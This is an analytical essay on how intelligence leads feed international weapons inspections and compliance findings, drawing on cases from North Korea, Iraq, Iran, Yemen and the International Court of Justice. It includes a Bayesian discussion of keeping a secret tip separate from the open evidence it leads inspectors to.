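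On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. It called the intelligence an American fabrication and said that accepting the inspection would "legitimize the espionage acts" of an enemy. It also predicted that if it refused, the United States would accuse it of refusing and take the matter to the Security Council. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Council.

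The finding rested on North Korea's refusals. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) lists the grounds: North Korea had failed to cooperate, had denied access to the two sites and to further information, and was blocking ordinary inspections of what it had declared. The Board separately found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons. It did not find that any had, or that the two sites held waste. Readers could check the refusals in the cables attached to the report without seeing the satellite pictures.

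But the pictures identified the sites and, as the former official remembers it, were enough to persuade the Board to back the inspection. North Korea's refusal of that inspection then became part of the breach. Its complaint therefore has some merit, because a rival could supply a false picture of a military base, wait for the accused state to refuse an inspection, and get a finding of breach. The complaint is weaker in this case because the agency's samples already justified asking for more information, which North Korea also withheld.

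An innocent state can usually show that a lead is false by letting the inspectors in, as happened with the site that the agency dropped in September. Access may expose real military secrets, and the agency offered to discuss arrangements to protect them. In Tucker's workshop report, John Walker, a British official, concluded from Britain's practice challenge inspections that no building is so sensitive that its owners cannot allow some form of access.

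The finding did not establish how much plutonium North Korea had. A deal with the United States in 1994 put off inspection of the two sites for years, and nearly a decade after the finding the IAEA still could not verify the 1992 declaration.

### How often the leads in Iraq were right

In North Korea, the IAEA's own measurements supported the leads. Blix had less evidence to act on in Iraq ten years later. By then he headed UNMOVIC, the UN commission that searched for chemical and biological weapons and banned missiles from 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003, while the IAEA covered nuclear weapons.

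Blix later told the Iraq Inquiry (2010), a British investigation into the war, that UNMOVIC received tips about roughly 100 sites and had time to visit about 30. It found no weapons of mass destruction at any of them, but the tips did lead to missile engines that Iraq had imported illegally and to a stash of nuclear documents. Blix had earlier counted three successes, according to the Los Angeles Times (2003), and an article published by the IAEA lists the third as empty chemical warheads. In 2010, however, he said that inspectors had found the chemical munitions on their own, at a site that Iraq had declared. The tips therefore produced something at two or three of about 30 sites, or 7% to 10%.

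British officials cited a higher success rate. Britain gave UNMOVIC about 30 pieces of intelligence on 19 sites. According to the Iraq Inquiry's report, inspectors visited seven of the sites, partly examined another and used ground-penetrating radar at one more. Blix complained that British witnesses seemed proud of "four hits out of ten", when the hits were only fragments. The success rate was anywhere from zero to 40%, depending on whose tips one counts and what qualifies as a hit.

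This record does not show that the visits were a mistake. In the earlier example, a visit was worthwhile if a tip had more than about a 5% chance of being true. If each of 30 tips had a 5% chance, independently of the others, inspectors would still have about a 21% chance of finding nothing at any of the 30 sites. These sites were also a small part of the 411 that UNMOVIC inspected, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

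In February 2003, after searches based on the intelligence had failed, Blix told Tony Blair, the British prime minister, that he had less faith in it, although he still tended to think that Iraq was hiding weapons. Blair answered that the intelligence was clear, according to the record quoted by the Iraq Inquiry. Within weeks the IAEA had also shown that documents about a supposed uranium deal with Niger were forged. Blix was using the intelligence to decide where to look, while Blair treated it as good enough for a conclusion.

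Even so, 30 disappointing visits could not prove that Iraq had no weapons. About 70 tips remained, and UNMOVIC could not rule out hidden stocks when it left. Blix did not conclude that Iraq had no weapons until the end of May 2003, he said in remarks published by the Carnegie Endowment (2004). By then the occupying powers had questioned many scientists and officials and offered rewards for tips about weapons stores, but had received no leads.

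### What each side gains and risks

Intelligence services and inspectorates keep working together despite such failures because, as Acton argues, their strengths are complementary. A service can spot the first signs of cheating, and an inspectorate can go in and check. Blix made a similar point in DW's *Blix Speaks of Personal Anger over Iraq*, that a satellite shows the top of a building but not what happens inside. When a service shares a lead, the inspectorate learns where to look and can check the service's suspicion.

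Acton notes that arms control agreements generally permit such sharing, which seems to have grown more common, particularly during the IAEA's investigation of Iran. It remains controversial because both sides take risks.

An intelligence service that shares a lead risks exposing its sources and methods, and Carnegie and Carson identify this risk as the main deterrent to states revealing what they know. An inspection can give a source away even if the file stays secret. If the team drives straight to Building 7 and asks to see the drains, the government will wonder who told them. UNMOVIC told its Iraqi escorts when a team would set out but not where it was going. This preserved surprise, but Iraq could still draw conclusions once the team arrived.

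An inspectorate with close ties to intelligence services risks losing the legitimacy it needs to gain access to sites. UNMOVIC's predecessor, UNSCOM, had inspectors who came from intelligence services and, Blix told the Iraq Inquiry, also did work for them. Its teams received their briefings at an American base in Bahrain and reported back there afterwards. Press reports of these ties discredited the whole organisation, which was one reason the Security Council replaced it. UNMOVIC's staff worked under UN contracts, and Blix's rule was that intelligence should flow one way, to the inspectors.

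Blix thought that in practice his staff had probably told providers whether their tips led to anything. An intelligence service needs this answer to correct its mistakes, but the answer also creates the "feedback loop" that Rauf and Kelley feared. Jenkins quotes a warning that governments could misuse intelligence and undermine the IAEA's independence if there is no proper mechanism for handling it. Acton still wants more intelligence sharing, and steps to make it less controversial.

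### Why the two bars must stay separate

A low bar for inspections makes sense only if a wasted visit does little harm, so other governments must not treat the visit as a sign of guilt. In the earlier example, if an inspection led them to cut off trade, a wasted one might do 50 units of harm instead of 5, and the tip would need a 33% chance of being true instead of 5%. The former IAEA official recalls that the agency had been reluctant to use special inspections because everyone would assume that it suspected the state.

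Mixing the two decisions also makes it easy to count the same tip twice. The service's report raised the suspicion about Building 7 from 10% to 31%, which is more than enough to justify a visit. Suppose the inspectors find only fresh concrete, and the council reasons that there must have been good grounds for sending them. If it treats those grounds as a second, independent report, its suspicion rises to 64%, although it has learned nothing new.

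A visit that finds nothing does not prove innocence either. Mohamed El Baradei, then head of the IAEA, wrote in UNIDIR's *On-site Inspections and Verification* (1999) that an inspection can confirm only that nothing irregular appears to be happening in one place at one time. A council already leaning towards a finding of guilt could easily take an empty building as a sign of successful concealment.

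Both treaties guard against this by making the council review the inspectors' report after the visit. But the same council also decides whether the visit goes ahead, and a lower bar for that decision can keep secret intelligence from influencing its later judgment. Under the test-ban treaty, an accuser with secret pictures may have to show them to dozens of governments to win 30 votes, and those governments will remember the pictures when they judge the state. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sets the lower bar, the inspection can go ahead without anyone on the council seeing the intelligence. This is a reason for drafters of inspection clauses, including those in proposed AI treaties, to prefer the chemical weapons rule, provided that the finding depends on what the inspectors bring back.

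## Replacing a lead with evidence that can be shown

Once inspectors can enter Building 7, the inspectorate still needs evidence it can show the accused government. It can collect physical samples, look for the same fact in an open source, question the government and test its answers, or try to persuade the intelligence service to release its original photograph. The IAEA has tried all of these, mostly in Iran.

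Sampling requires a surviving trace, permission to enter the site and a very clean laboratory. Jacques Baute, who assessed intelligence on Iraq for the IAEA, told PNNL that contamination in the field or during handling can make a sample look incriminating. Sampling can also be slow. According to the IAEA director general's report *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), the agency asked in January 2020 to sample two sites that Iran had not declared. Iran refused until late August, and the agency had results to send to Iran in January 2021.

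An open source can work faster if the fact was visible to outsiders. Commercial satellite images are useful because the accused government can buy them too. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) describes a dispute over Parchin, an Iranian military complex. In October 2015 Iran challenged the agency's satellite pictures with its own aerial photograph. Within seven weeks the agency acquired new images from several sources, one of them commercial. These images supported earlier signs that a large cylindrical object had been at Parchin in the summer of 2000.

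Questions work only if the government answers and someone can check what it says. Under a timetable agreed in 2015, Iran sent written explanations on 15 August, the IAEA replied with questions on 8 September, and the final report came out on 2 December. Some of Iran's answers failed simple checks. Iran said it had developed fast-acting detonators to prevent accidents with explosives, and in 2014 it listed five such accidents. The IAEA found that they did not fit the dates of the detonator programme and were unrelated to it. Iran then listed six more, which fitted the dates, but at least one did not appear to involve a detonator.

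Inspectors' questions are a weaker test if the accused government knows them beforehand. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) says the agency had conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents, including questions inspectors planned to ask.

The provider decides whether the original can be released, and may agree quickly, partly or never. In 2019 the agency sent Iran photographs and other documents along with its questions about three sites. Iran later said the photographs of bunkers at one site, Marivan, were fabricated. The agency could answer that the photographs matched both commercial satellite images and what its inspectors had seen there.

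### Turquzabad, 2018 to 2025

In April 2018 Netanyahu announced that Israel's secret services had stolen half a ton of Iranian documents about a nuclear weapons programme. Israel shared them with the IAEA, according to *IAEA Verification Activities* (Maslov and Ustinov, 2020). On 27 September, in the UN speech in which he accused the agency of inaction, Netanyahu said that Iran was keeping nuclear equipment and material in a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran.

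From early November, commercial satellite images showed scraping and landscaping at the site. In January 2019 the agency asked Iran whether it had stored nuclear material or done nuclear work there, and Iran said no. In February the agency asked about containers that had come and gone since 2010. Later that month its inspectors visited and took samples, five months after the speech.

The samples contained "anthropogenic" particles of natural uranium, meaning that people had processed it. Their composition suggested uranium conversion, the chemical processing that prepares uranium for enrichment or for making metal. Further analysis, the results of which the agency sent to Iran in September 2020, also found particles of low-enriched and slightly depleted uranium. These resembled particles the agency had found in Iran years earlier and traced to imported centrifuge parts.

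Iran offered an explanation for the natural uranium, which the agency judged not technically credible, and none for the other particles. By 2022 Iran's only new explanation was that a third party might have contaminated the site as sabotage, and the agency noted that Iran had given no evidence for this. In its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a reply that the agency circulated, Iran said that its security authorities had since found clues to sabotage and that it had presented them to a senior agency official on 28 May 2025.

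The Board of Governors had meanwhile passed several resolutions urging Iran to cooperate. It passed one in June 2024 by 20 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024). That November the Board asked for a comprehensive report, which the director general delivered on 31 May 2025. The report concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Turquzabad and two other sites, Varamin and Lavisan-Shian. The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025) quotes the report's description of an "undeclared structured nuclear program" that lasted until the early 2000s.

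On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) gives the vote as 19 in favour and 3 against (China, Russia and Burkina Faso), with 11 abstentions. Two of the Board's 35 members did not vote. Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025) reports that this was the first such finding against Iran in 20 years and that Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment plant.

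The finding came nearly seven years after the speech. The agency took five months to get a sample and spent most of the remaining time asking Iran to explain what the sample contained.

### What the 2025 finding rests on

The IAEA Board's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), bases its finding of a breach on Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons, but it did not find that any had. As with North Korea in 1993, the evidence for the breach is mostly the agency's requests and the government's responses, which both sides have on file.

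Iran argued in 2020 that passing on papers based on "fabricated information" from intelligence services did not oblige it to answer, as Maslov and Ustinov report. The uranium particles are the best reply, because they needed explaining no matter who had supplied the tip. But the Board also noted conclusions about Iran's past activities, some of which depend much more on supplied documents.

| Conclusion | What the agency gathered or measured | What others supplied, or the agency has not sourced |
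|---|---|---|
| Processed uranium was present at Turquzabad and Varamin | Samples from 2019 and 2020 | Tips about where to look |
| Iran kept nuclear material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad | Samples, and commercial images of containers and earthworks | The original allegation |
| Varamin was a pilot plant for processing uranium from 1999 to 2003 | Samples consistent with uranium conversion | Information about the plant's purpose and equipment |
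| Iran drilled a uranium disc at Lavisan-Shian in 2003 | Inconclusive checks at a declared laboratory | Photographs and other documents |
| Uranium was missing from experiments in 1995–2000 | The agency's measurements and Iran's own accounts | Nothing essential |

The replacement evidence is weakest for Lavisan-Shian. The agency had indications that in 2003 Iran had drilled a disc of natural uranium metal, one of ten that together weighed about 10 kg, and processed the flakes. It looked for the disc at a declared laboratory and could not identify it, but Iran might have melted it down and recast it. Iran had levelled Lavisan-Shian in 2003 and 2004, and the agency saw no value in another visit.

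In a document published by the IAEA, Iran says that the agency took soil and plant samples at the site in 2004 and found no contamination, but Albright and colleagues write that Iran had cleared the site so thoroughly that sampling was impossible. The agency still concluded that the drilling took place. It seems to have used supplied material as evidence, because its attempts to replace that material had failed.

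At Marivan, the agency's own samples stopped supporting the suspicion in 2023, when Iran gave a possible explanation for the depleted uranium particles found there. The agency stopped treating the matter as outstanding, but it still believed that Iran had planned to use nuclear material at the site, according to another report by the director general, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The agency had based that view largely on other information, including photographs. In 2025 the Board left Marivan out of its list of sites with undeclared material.

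The agency's conclusions from its own measurements can also change. In 2011 it found that several kilograms of natural uranium might be missing from the records of old experiments at the laboratory. In 2014 it decided that the gap was within measurement error. Iran later sent leftover metal and waste from the laboratory to another plant to be dissolved, and the waste contained less uranium than Iran had declared. In May 2024 the agency told Iran that measurement error could not explain the missing amount. Iran rejects that result, but both sides can at least argue about the quantities from the same accounts.

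In its 2025 reply, Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA says the report's main assessments come "entirely" from Israeli documents, which isn't true of the particles or the commercial images. It is harder to dismiss Iran's complaint that nobody had ever asked it about the equipment and uranium hexafluoride cylinders that the report places at Varamin, or given it supporting documents. Iran also says it had received no information about particles that reportedly matched at Turquzabad and the laboratory, but a footnote in the agency's report contradicts this. If Iran is right, the agency told the Board about these points before Iran had a chance to answer them.

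The supplied documents were still valuable as leads. In 2015 the agency had found no sign of an undeclared nuclear fuel cycle in Iran beyond what Iran had admitted. It asked about Varamin in 2019, the year after Israel announced it had the archive. Samples taken there in 2020 contained uranium particles that Iran has never explained to the agency's satisfaction.

### Iran since the finding

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the day after the vote, and the United States followed. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran and the agency agreed on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites, but that Iran formally cancelled it after another Board resolution that November. The IAEA (2026) reports that it reminded Iran of its duty to account for those facilities and their nuclear material. In February 2026 the agency was still urging Iran to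 allow inspections of all its nuclear sites, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* (2026).

On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the breach it had found in 2025. The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* explains that this required a separate resolution. China, Russia and Niger voted against it, eight countries abstained and one did not vote because it was in arrears, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That leaves 23 votes in favour, four more than in 2025. Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "political tool" and suggested that inspections were impossible for now. While inspectors stay out, they cannot collect new evidence that might strengthen the case or help clear Iran.

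### The "alleged studies"

The agency has had more trouble replacing an older set of documents, which it calls the "alleged studies". They describe work in Iran, mainly in 2002 and 2003, on producing uranium salts and on fitting a new spherical payload into the Shahab 3 missile. They also cover a firing system for the payload and safety arrangements for a nuclear test. Jenkins cites the journalist Gareth Porter's claim that German intelligence got the documents in 2004 from a member of the Mujahideen-e-Khalq, an Iranian opposition group.

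In November 2011 the agency published a 14-page annex about possible weapons work. The annex drew on the alleged studies and many other sources, including ten member states and a foreign scientist who had worked on the programme, according to Global Issues' *IRAN* (2011). The agency judged the information to be "overall, credible". It concluded that Iran had carried out activities relevant to developing a nuclear explosive device, that these had formed a structured programme before the end of 2003, and that some might still be going on.

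In its more limited 2015 assessment, the agency concluded that Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating such work before the end of 2003, and that some activities continued afterwards without coordination. The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program* quotes the agency's finding that the activities did not get beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain technical skills. The agency had no credible indications of relevant activities after 2009.

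Critics had reasons to suspect forgery. The alleged studies reportedly came from a sworn enemy of the Iranian government, and Jenkins says they contain errors and oddities that nobody has satisfactorily explained. El Baradei initially doubted them. In autumn 2007 he was close to resolving the agency's last questions about Iran, which angered the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Jenkins suggests that someone may then have been tempted to produce material that appeared to corroborate the studies. By early 2008 new information had apparently corroborated them, and the agency was treating them as a serious concern.

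*Amano's New Report Repetition of Unfounded Claims*, an Iranian rebuttal published by Iran Watch, says that Iran gave the agency a 117-page study showing that the documents were fake. The rebuttal adds that Persian texts, seals, signatures and letterheads do not prove that a document came from an Iranian organisation.

The agency argued in its defence that information from many sources agreed on the technical content, the people and organisations involved, and the dates. In a statement published by the IAEA, Amano called the 2015 assessment "factual, technically sound and balanced". Agreement between sources is some evidence of authenticity, but a competent forger, especially one who had seen the earlier documents, would also make names and dates match.

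Checks against evidence outside the documents are more convincing, and the agency made several. Iran confirmed much of what the agency had heard about how the organisations were connected. It also confirmed that a foreign weapons expert had been in the country from 1996 to 2001, but said that he was working on nanodiamonds. The agency found passages and measurements in published Iranian papers that matched information governments had supplied about computer modelling of a bomb. Inspectors visited two workshops described in the alleged studies and saw a video of the outside of a third, and all three matched the description.

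However, a forger with good sources could have described real workshops, and visiting them in 2015 could not establish what they had made in 2003. The agency also judged the design for producing uranium salts to be technically flawed and worse than what Iran already had in its declared programme. That might point to a forger who knew little chemistry, or to a weak early project. The agency acknowledged that the only information it had received about preparations for a nuclear test and about the firing system came from the alleged studies. Outsiders could have judged the rest more easily if the agency had stated as clearly which parts of each claim it had confirmed itself.

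A small mistake can also make supplied information misleading. In 2011 the agency placed a large explosives experiment "in the region of" Marivan, a town in western Iran. By 2015 it had decided that Marivan was the name of the test site. The site inspectors sampled in 2020 was near Abadeh, hundreds of kilometres from the town.

### The Niger letters

The agency had an easier task with the letters about Iraq buying uranium from Niger, because it eventually obtained the documents. At first it had heard only statements that Iraq had imported uranium from Africa. Baute recalls that it took a few months to get the source, which was about a dozen pages of letters and other papers. Once he had spent a couple of hours with them, it was "obvious that these documents were wrong".

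El Baradei told the Security Council in March 2003 that the agency had compared the form, contents and signatures of the letters with those of genuine correspondence from Niger's government. The agency concluded that the letters were not authentic, and outside experts agreed.

Baute also checked tips against his team's broader knowledge of Iraq's nuclear programme, which he considers the key to judging any tip. The team knew the programme so well that it could quickly tell whether a defector's story was new or a rehash of something that had been true fifteen years earlier. When a report was new and contradicted everything else, the team investigated further. It always had to consider that the report might be flawed, and to look for the flaw.

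Baute was disappointed that so many people in national governments had handled the letters without stopping them. He thinks analysts had shaped their work to please their superiors, who expected proof that Iraq had resumed its programme. This is a reason to show originals to somebody outside the provider's chain of command. The accused government is often best placed to expose a forgery, since it knows its own letterheads and officials. But it also has the most reason to call a genuine document fake, so its opinion is worth little until someone checks the details it points to. Iran never got to examine the alleged studies in full, so nobody could test its objections or the agency's confidence in this way.

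### What makes replacement possible

Uranium is unusually helpful to inspectors because tiny particles of it can survive a clean-up. Iran demolished most of the buildings at Varamin in 2004, and inspectors still found particles there 16 years later. They also found particles at Turquzabad after the site had been scraped for months to clean it.

They were less successful at Parchin. Governments had told the agency that the cylinder was a chamber for testing explosives relevant to a bomb. After the agency asked for access in February 2012, satellite images showed Iran covering the main building, replacing parts of its walls and roof, demolishing five other structures and scraping the ground. When inspectors got their samples in September 2015, the cylinder was gone, and the two particles of apparently processed uranium they found were too few to indicate nuclear work, so the agency could not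 prove the accusation. But the samples contained no explosive compounds or ingredients for them, which undermined Iran's claim that the building had always stored chemicals for explosives.

Access mattered as much as the trace. The agency visited Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan under the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors go well beyond a country's declared nuclear sites. Iran applied it provisionally from January 2016 to February 2021. Even so, both 2020 visits needed a political deal, and Iran describes them as voluntary. If Netanyahu had made the speech three years later, the agency would have had to rely on Iran's goodwill or on a special inspection, which North Korea had refused. Inspectors in Iraq in 2002 could go anywhere at any time. Baute says even an empty site was a useful result, because it confirmed that nothing was wrong there.

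An accused government should also be able to repeat the test. It can buy a commercial satellite image and hire its own analysts, or challenge the image with a better one, as Iran tried to do over Parchin. To repeat a test on samples, it needs some of the material. The 2022 report describes the agency sending Iran results and asking for explanations, but does not mention giving it part of the samples. Sharing them may have made little difference in this case, because Iran mainly disputes how the particles got there.

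A second laboratory cannot settle that question. Suppose that swabs from the drains of Building 7 would test positive 90% of the time if the plant made nerve agent. Without the secret tip, the suspicion starts at the original 10%. If laboratory error would produce a positive result at an innocent plant only once in a thousand times, a positive result raises the suspicion to 99%. But if there is also about a 5% chance that somebody planted traces in an innocent plant's drains, the same result raises it only to about 67%. Repeating the analysis would not help, because planted traces would test positive again.

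The agency needs other evidence to answer a claim of sabotage. At Turquzabad it has images of containers leaving and of earthworks before the inspectors arrived. Iran says that moving containers was normal at a scrap yard and that a tenant altered the ground at the landlord's request. A saboteur would have had to plant several kinds of uranium at Turquzabad and more at Varamin, which Iran had largely demolished years before. Sabotage looks unlikely on this evidence, but Israel, which Iran blames for supplying the documents, has carried out covert operations inside Iran. Iran has offered the agency more information about the supposed sabotage network, which the agency could treat like any other lead.

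## Checking that the new evidence stands without the secret

Suppose that an intelligence service's tip leads inspectors to run a test at Building 7, and the test comes back positive. Under a lead-only rule, the inspectorate may count only its own evidence. To check that it has followed this rule, officials can exclude the tip and anything that merely repeats it, then see whether the remaining evidence is enough for a finding. They keep the test result, even though the tip led to it.

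### The calculation with and without the tip

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, shows how much a finding depends on the tip. It is simplest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 99 mean one guilty plant for every 99 innocent ones, which is a probability of 1%. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (chance of the evidence if the plant is guilty ÷ chance of the evidence if it is innocent)

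The factor in brackets measures how strong the evidence is. Suppose one chemical plant in a hundred makes nerve agent, so the odds that Building 7 makes it start at 1 to 99. A tip like the service's is 20 times as likely about a guilty plant as about an innocent one, so its factor is 20. The inspectors' quick field test comes back positive at 90% of guilty plants and 3% of innocent ones, so a positive result has a factor of 30.

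| What the inspectorate counts | Odds of guilt | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| The tip alone | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| The field test alone | 30 to 99 | 23% |
| The tip and the field test | 600 to 99 | 86% |

The secret tip changes the charge from probably false to much more likely true than false. A finding now would therefore rest on the tip, even if the published reasons mentioned only the field test.

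Suppose the inspectorate wants to be 95% sure, which means odds of 19 to 1. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, it needs open evidence with a combined factor of 19 × 99, or 1,881. If it could count the tip, it would need only a twentieth of that, about 94. The factors of tests with independent errors multiply, so two field tests have a combined factor of 900, which gives 90% without the tip. Three give more than 99%. With the tip, two would be enough, so in this example the inspectorate needs only one more good test under the lead-only rule.

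Few bodies could put reliable numbers on their evidence, and the starting odds are usually the least reliable number. If one plant in ten made nerve agent, the inspectorate would need evidence that raised the odds by a factor of only 171. The tip can also easily influence the starting odds. An official who says that Building 7 always looked suspicious, with perhaps a one in six chance of guilt, may already have counted the tip, because the tip alone would raise the chance to about one in six. The starting odds should come from something that the accused government can see, such as how often inspectors have found violations at similar plants.

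### When the factors cannot be multiplied

Multiplying the factors assumes that the tip and the test are independent once we know whether the plant is guilty. Among innocent plants, those that attract a tip must be no more likely than the others to test positive, and the same must hold among guilty plants.

The same innocent cause can easily produce both the tip and the positive test. A pesticide plant, for example, may use a chemical that alarms a worker and also sets off the field test. If innocent plants that attract such tips test positive 30% of the time instead of 3%, the test's factor falls from 30 to 3, and the tip and the test together give a probability of 38% instead of 86%.

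The 30% error rate still applies even if an official strikes out the tip, because the tip led the inspectors to choose Building 7. The test alone then raises the probability only to about 3%. An official who used the general error rate would wrongly put it at 23%.

Choosing a site because of a lead does not bias the result if the test is as reliable there as anywhere else. For example, a swab from a drain gives the same result no matter who suggested testing it. The inspectorate can check the test's reliability by running it at similar plants that nobody has accused.

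Bias can also come from reporting only the positive results. Suppose that the service sends tips about 30 sites in one country and the inspectors test them all. If every site is innocent, there is a 60% chance that at least one tests positive. If one site is guilty, the chance is 96%. A report that "a suspected site" tested positive therefore multiplies the odds that the country is cheating by only about 1.6. Readers can work this out only if the inspectorate also reports the sites where it found nothing. Sites chosen on tips also can't be used to estimate how common cheating is, because the tips were meant to pick out the worst ones.

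### How the secret gets back in

If the provider of a tip can plant what the inspectors find, the assumption that the tip and the result are independent fails completely, because the provider controls both. This limits how strong physical traces can be as evidence. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that somebody has planted traces at an innocent site named in a tip, a positive result can multiply the odds by at most 100, however good the laboratory is. To get a factor of 1,881 from traces alone, the inspectorate would have to put the chance of planting below 1 in 1,881. Otherwise it needs evidence that the provider could not have tampered with, such as a foreign supplier's sales records or a commercial satellite image from before the tip.

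Two governments can also pass on the same secret without realising it, as when two services repeat one worker's account. This is called circular reporting, and it makes a single claim look independently confirmed. It can also happen through the press. If an official briefs a journalist on the secret and the inspectorate finds the article, the article looks like open evidence but should be excluded along with the tip. The inspectorate can ask each provider whether it has its own source or got the information from a partner. A provider can answer without naming anybody, and if it refuses, the safe course is to count the two reports as one.

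A claim can lose its origin as it moves from one body to another. A government gives a panel information and asks not to be named. The panel attributes the claim to "a member state", a sanctions committee cites the panel, and a court cites the committee. The claim gains authority at each step, though nobody has checked it again.

### Iranian missiles in Yemen

In 2017 the Houthis, an armed movement that held Yemen's capital, fired missiles deep into Saudi Arabia, which was leading a military coalition against them. A UN arms embargo had applied to the Houthis since April 2015. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2018) concluded that the missiles were of Iranian origin and that Iran had violated the embargo by failing to prevent their supply.

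The panel went to Riyadh in November and December 2017 to inspect the wreckage. It found the fuel and oxidiser tanks in the reverse of the usual order. Among known missiles of this class, only the obsolete Scud-A and Iran's Qiam-1 had that layout. Like the Qiam-1, the missile had no tail fins. Three parts had marks very similar to an Iranian company's logo. The panel judged that the makers of the Qiam-1 had almost certainly built this missile as a lighter version, and that it had reached Yemen in sections for assembly there.

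The missile's range is known only from governments' military systems. Data from a Patriot air defence system put the November flight at 1,043 km, while data from an early warning system suggested 937 km. Both figures are far beyond the 600 km range of the Scud-C missiles that the Houthis and their allies already had. The case that the missile was Iranian does not depend on those figures, because any engineer with access to the wreckage could check the tanks and fins.

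But the panel saw the wreckage in Saudi Arabia, which was at war with the Houthis and had an obvious interest in blaming Iran. Faking the wreckage would have required parts of a very unusual missile, so planting seems unlikely. The panel was better protected against planted evidence when it studied the Houthis' drones, some of which coalition forces had recovered. It traced at least two of their components and found that suppliers had sent them to Iran after the embargo began. That evidence comes partly from commercial records outside the coalition's control, and it also helps date the transfer.

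The dispute was mainly about the panel's next step, which was to find Iran in breach because it had given no information about how the parts had changed hands. The panel made this finding even though it wrote that it had "no evidence as to the identity of the supplier, or any intermediary third party". Enrico Carisch, a former UN sanctions investigator, called the allegation "contrived" in PassBlue's *Playing Fair With Sanctions*. The embargo required states to take "the necessary measures" to prevent supply, but nobody had defined those measures. According to Carisch, in 20 years of UN sanctions no one had used this routine wording to accuse a state of negligence.

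In the panel's defence, it did not need to name the supplier, because failing to prevent a transfer is a different charge from making one. Iran was also best placed to explain how parts made there had left the country. The panel wrote to Iran about the logo on 9 and 12 December, told it of the finding on 15 December and gave its report to the sanctions committee on 9 January. It visited Iran the following week and attached Iran's response to the published report.

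Carisch has the stronger argument on the breach. The panel made a strong case that the missiles came from Iran. But its finding that Iran had failed in its duty depended less on secret information than on an adverse inference from Iran's silence, and it also relied on a standard that the panel never spelled out.

The panel was stricter about explosive boats that the Houthis had used. The United Arab Emirates, a coalition member, had given information about a captured boat to the United States and a private arms research company, but did not give the panel full access. The panel had seen photographs and other people's analysis, but it made no finding about the boats because this material did not meet the working group's 2006 standards. It also found the Emirates in breach for denying access. The panel was less strict about some homemade sea mines, where it used uncorroborated pictures from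 social media because they matched a confidential eyewitness's description. Without the eyewitness, the reader has only pictures that the panel said it would not normally use.

Governments quickly cited the missile finding. A press release in Iran Watch's *Ambassador Haley on the Release of a U.N. Report Identifying Iranian Violations* (2018) said that the UN report "validates the United States' concerns". The report could validate those concerns only to the extent that the panel's evidence did not come from the United States and its partners. France, Germany, Britain and the United States expressed "grave concerns" over the finding in a statement of 27 February, reproduced in Iran Watch's *Joint Statement by France, Germany, the United Kingdom, and the United States* (2018).

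PassBlue recounts that Britain also put the finding into a draft Security Council resolution, which 11 of the 15 members supported. Russia vetoed it, and the Council adopted a Russian text that left the missiles out. Without the veto, an inference by five experts would have become the Council's position within weeks. Carisch wanted sanctions committees to check that a panel's evidence is authentic, that the panel followed its own methods and that the accused had a chance to reply. The *High Level Review of United Nations Sanctions* had recommended that expert groups develop standards of evidence together with other UN investigative bodies, although some experts feared that uniform rules would reduce their flexibility and independence.

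### How the International Court of Justice used panel reports

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, had to decide how much weight to give panel reports when the Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda over its military intervention there. Congo accused Ugandan forces of looting its natural resources, and relied partly on reports by a UN panel, though not a sanctions panel. As Kapoor notes, the Security Council set it up in 2000 to study how the exploitation of resources was prolonging the war.

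The International Court of Justice (2005) said it would treat with caution any material that was prepared specially for the case or came from a single source. It preferred evidence given at the time of the events by people with direct knowledge of them, and gave particular attention to reliable admissions against a state's own interest. It also gave weight to evidence that no impartial person had challenged. This last test works badly for secret information because outsiders who haven't seen the information can't challenge it.

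The judges applied this caution to Congo's claim that Ugandan troops had joined an airborne attack on Kitona, a base in the country's far west, in August 1998. Congo offered press articles, but some relied on a single news agency report, one came from a source with an interest in the matter and another gave no sources. One writer described 150 Ugandan troops, while another described a battalion of several hundred. Congo's own letters and statements from the time had blamed only Rwanda. The court held that Congo had not proved Uganda's involvement.

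The court has said that press reports can be useful when they are "wholly consistent and concordant" on the main facts. This test would not catch circular reporting, since articles that copy one source also agree. It is safer to combine the test with the court's caution about single sources.

The court had a much better source on the looting. Uganda had set up a judicial inquiry under Judge David Porter in May 2001, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* (2005). Experienced judges had cross-examined people directly involved, including senior Ugandan officers, and both governments accepted the inquiry's report. The court said it had enough convincing evidence to decide from this report and from the UN panel's reports "to the extent that they have later proved to be probative".

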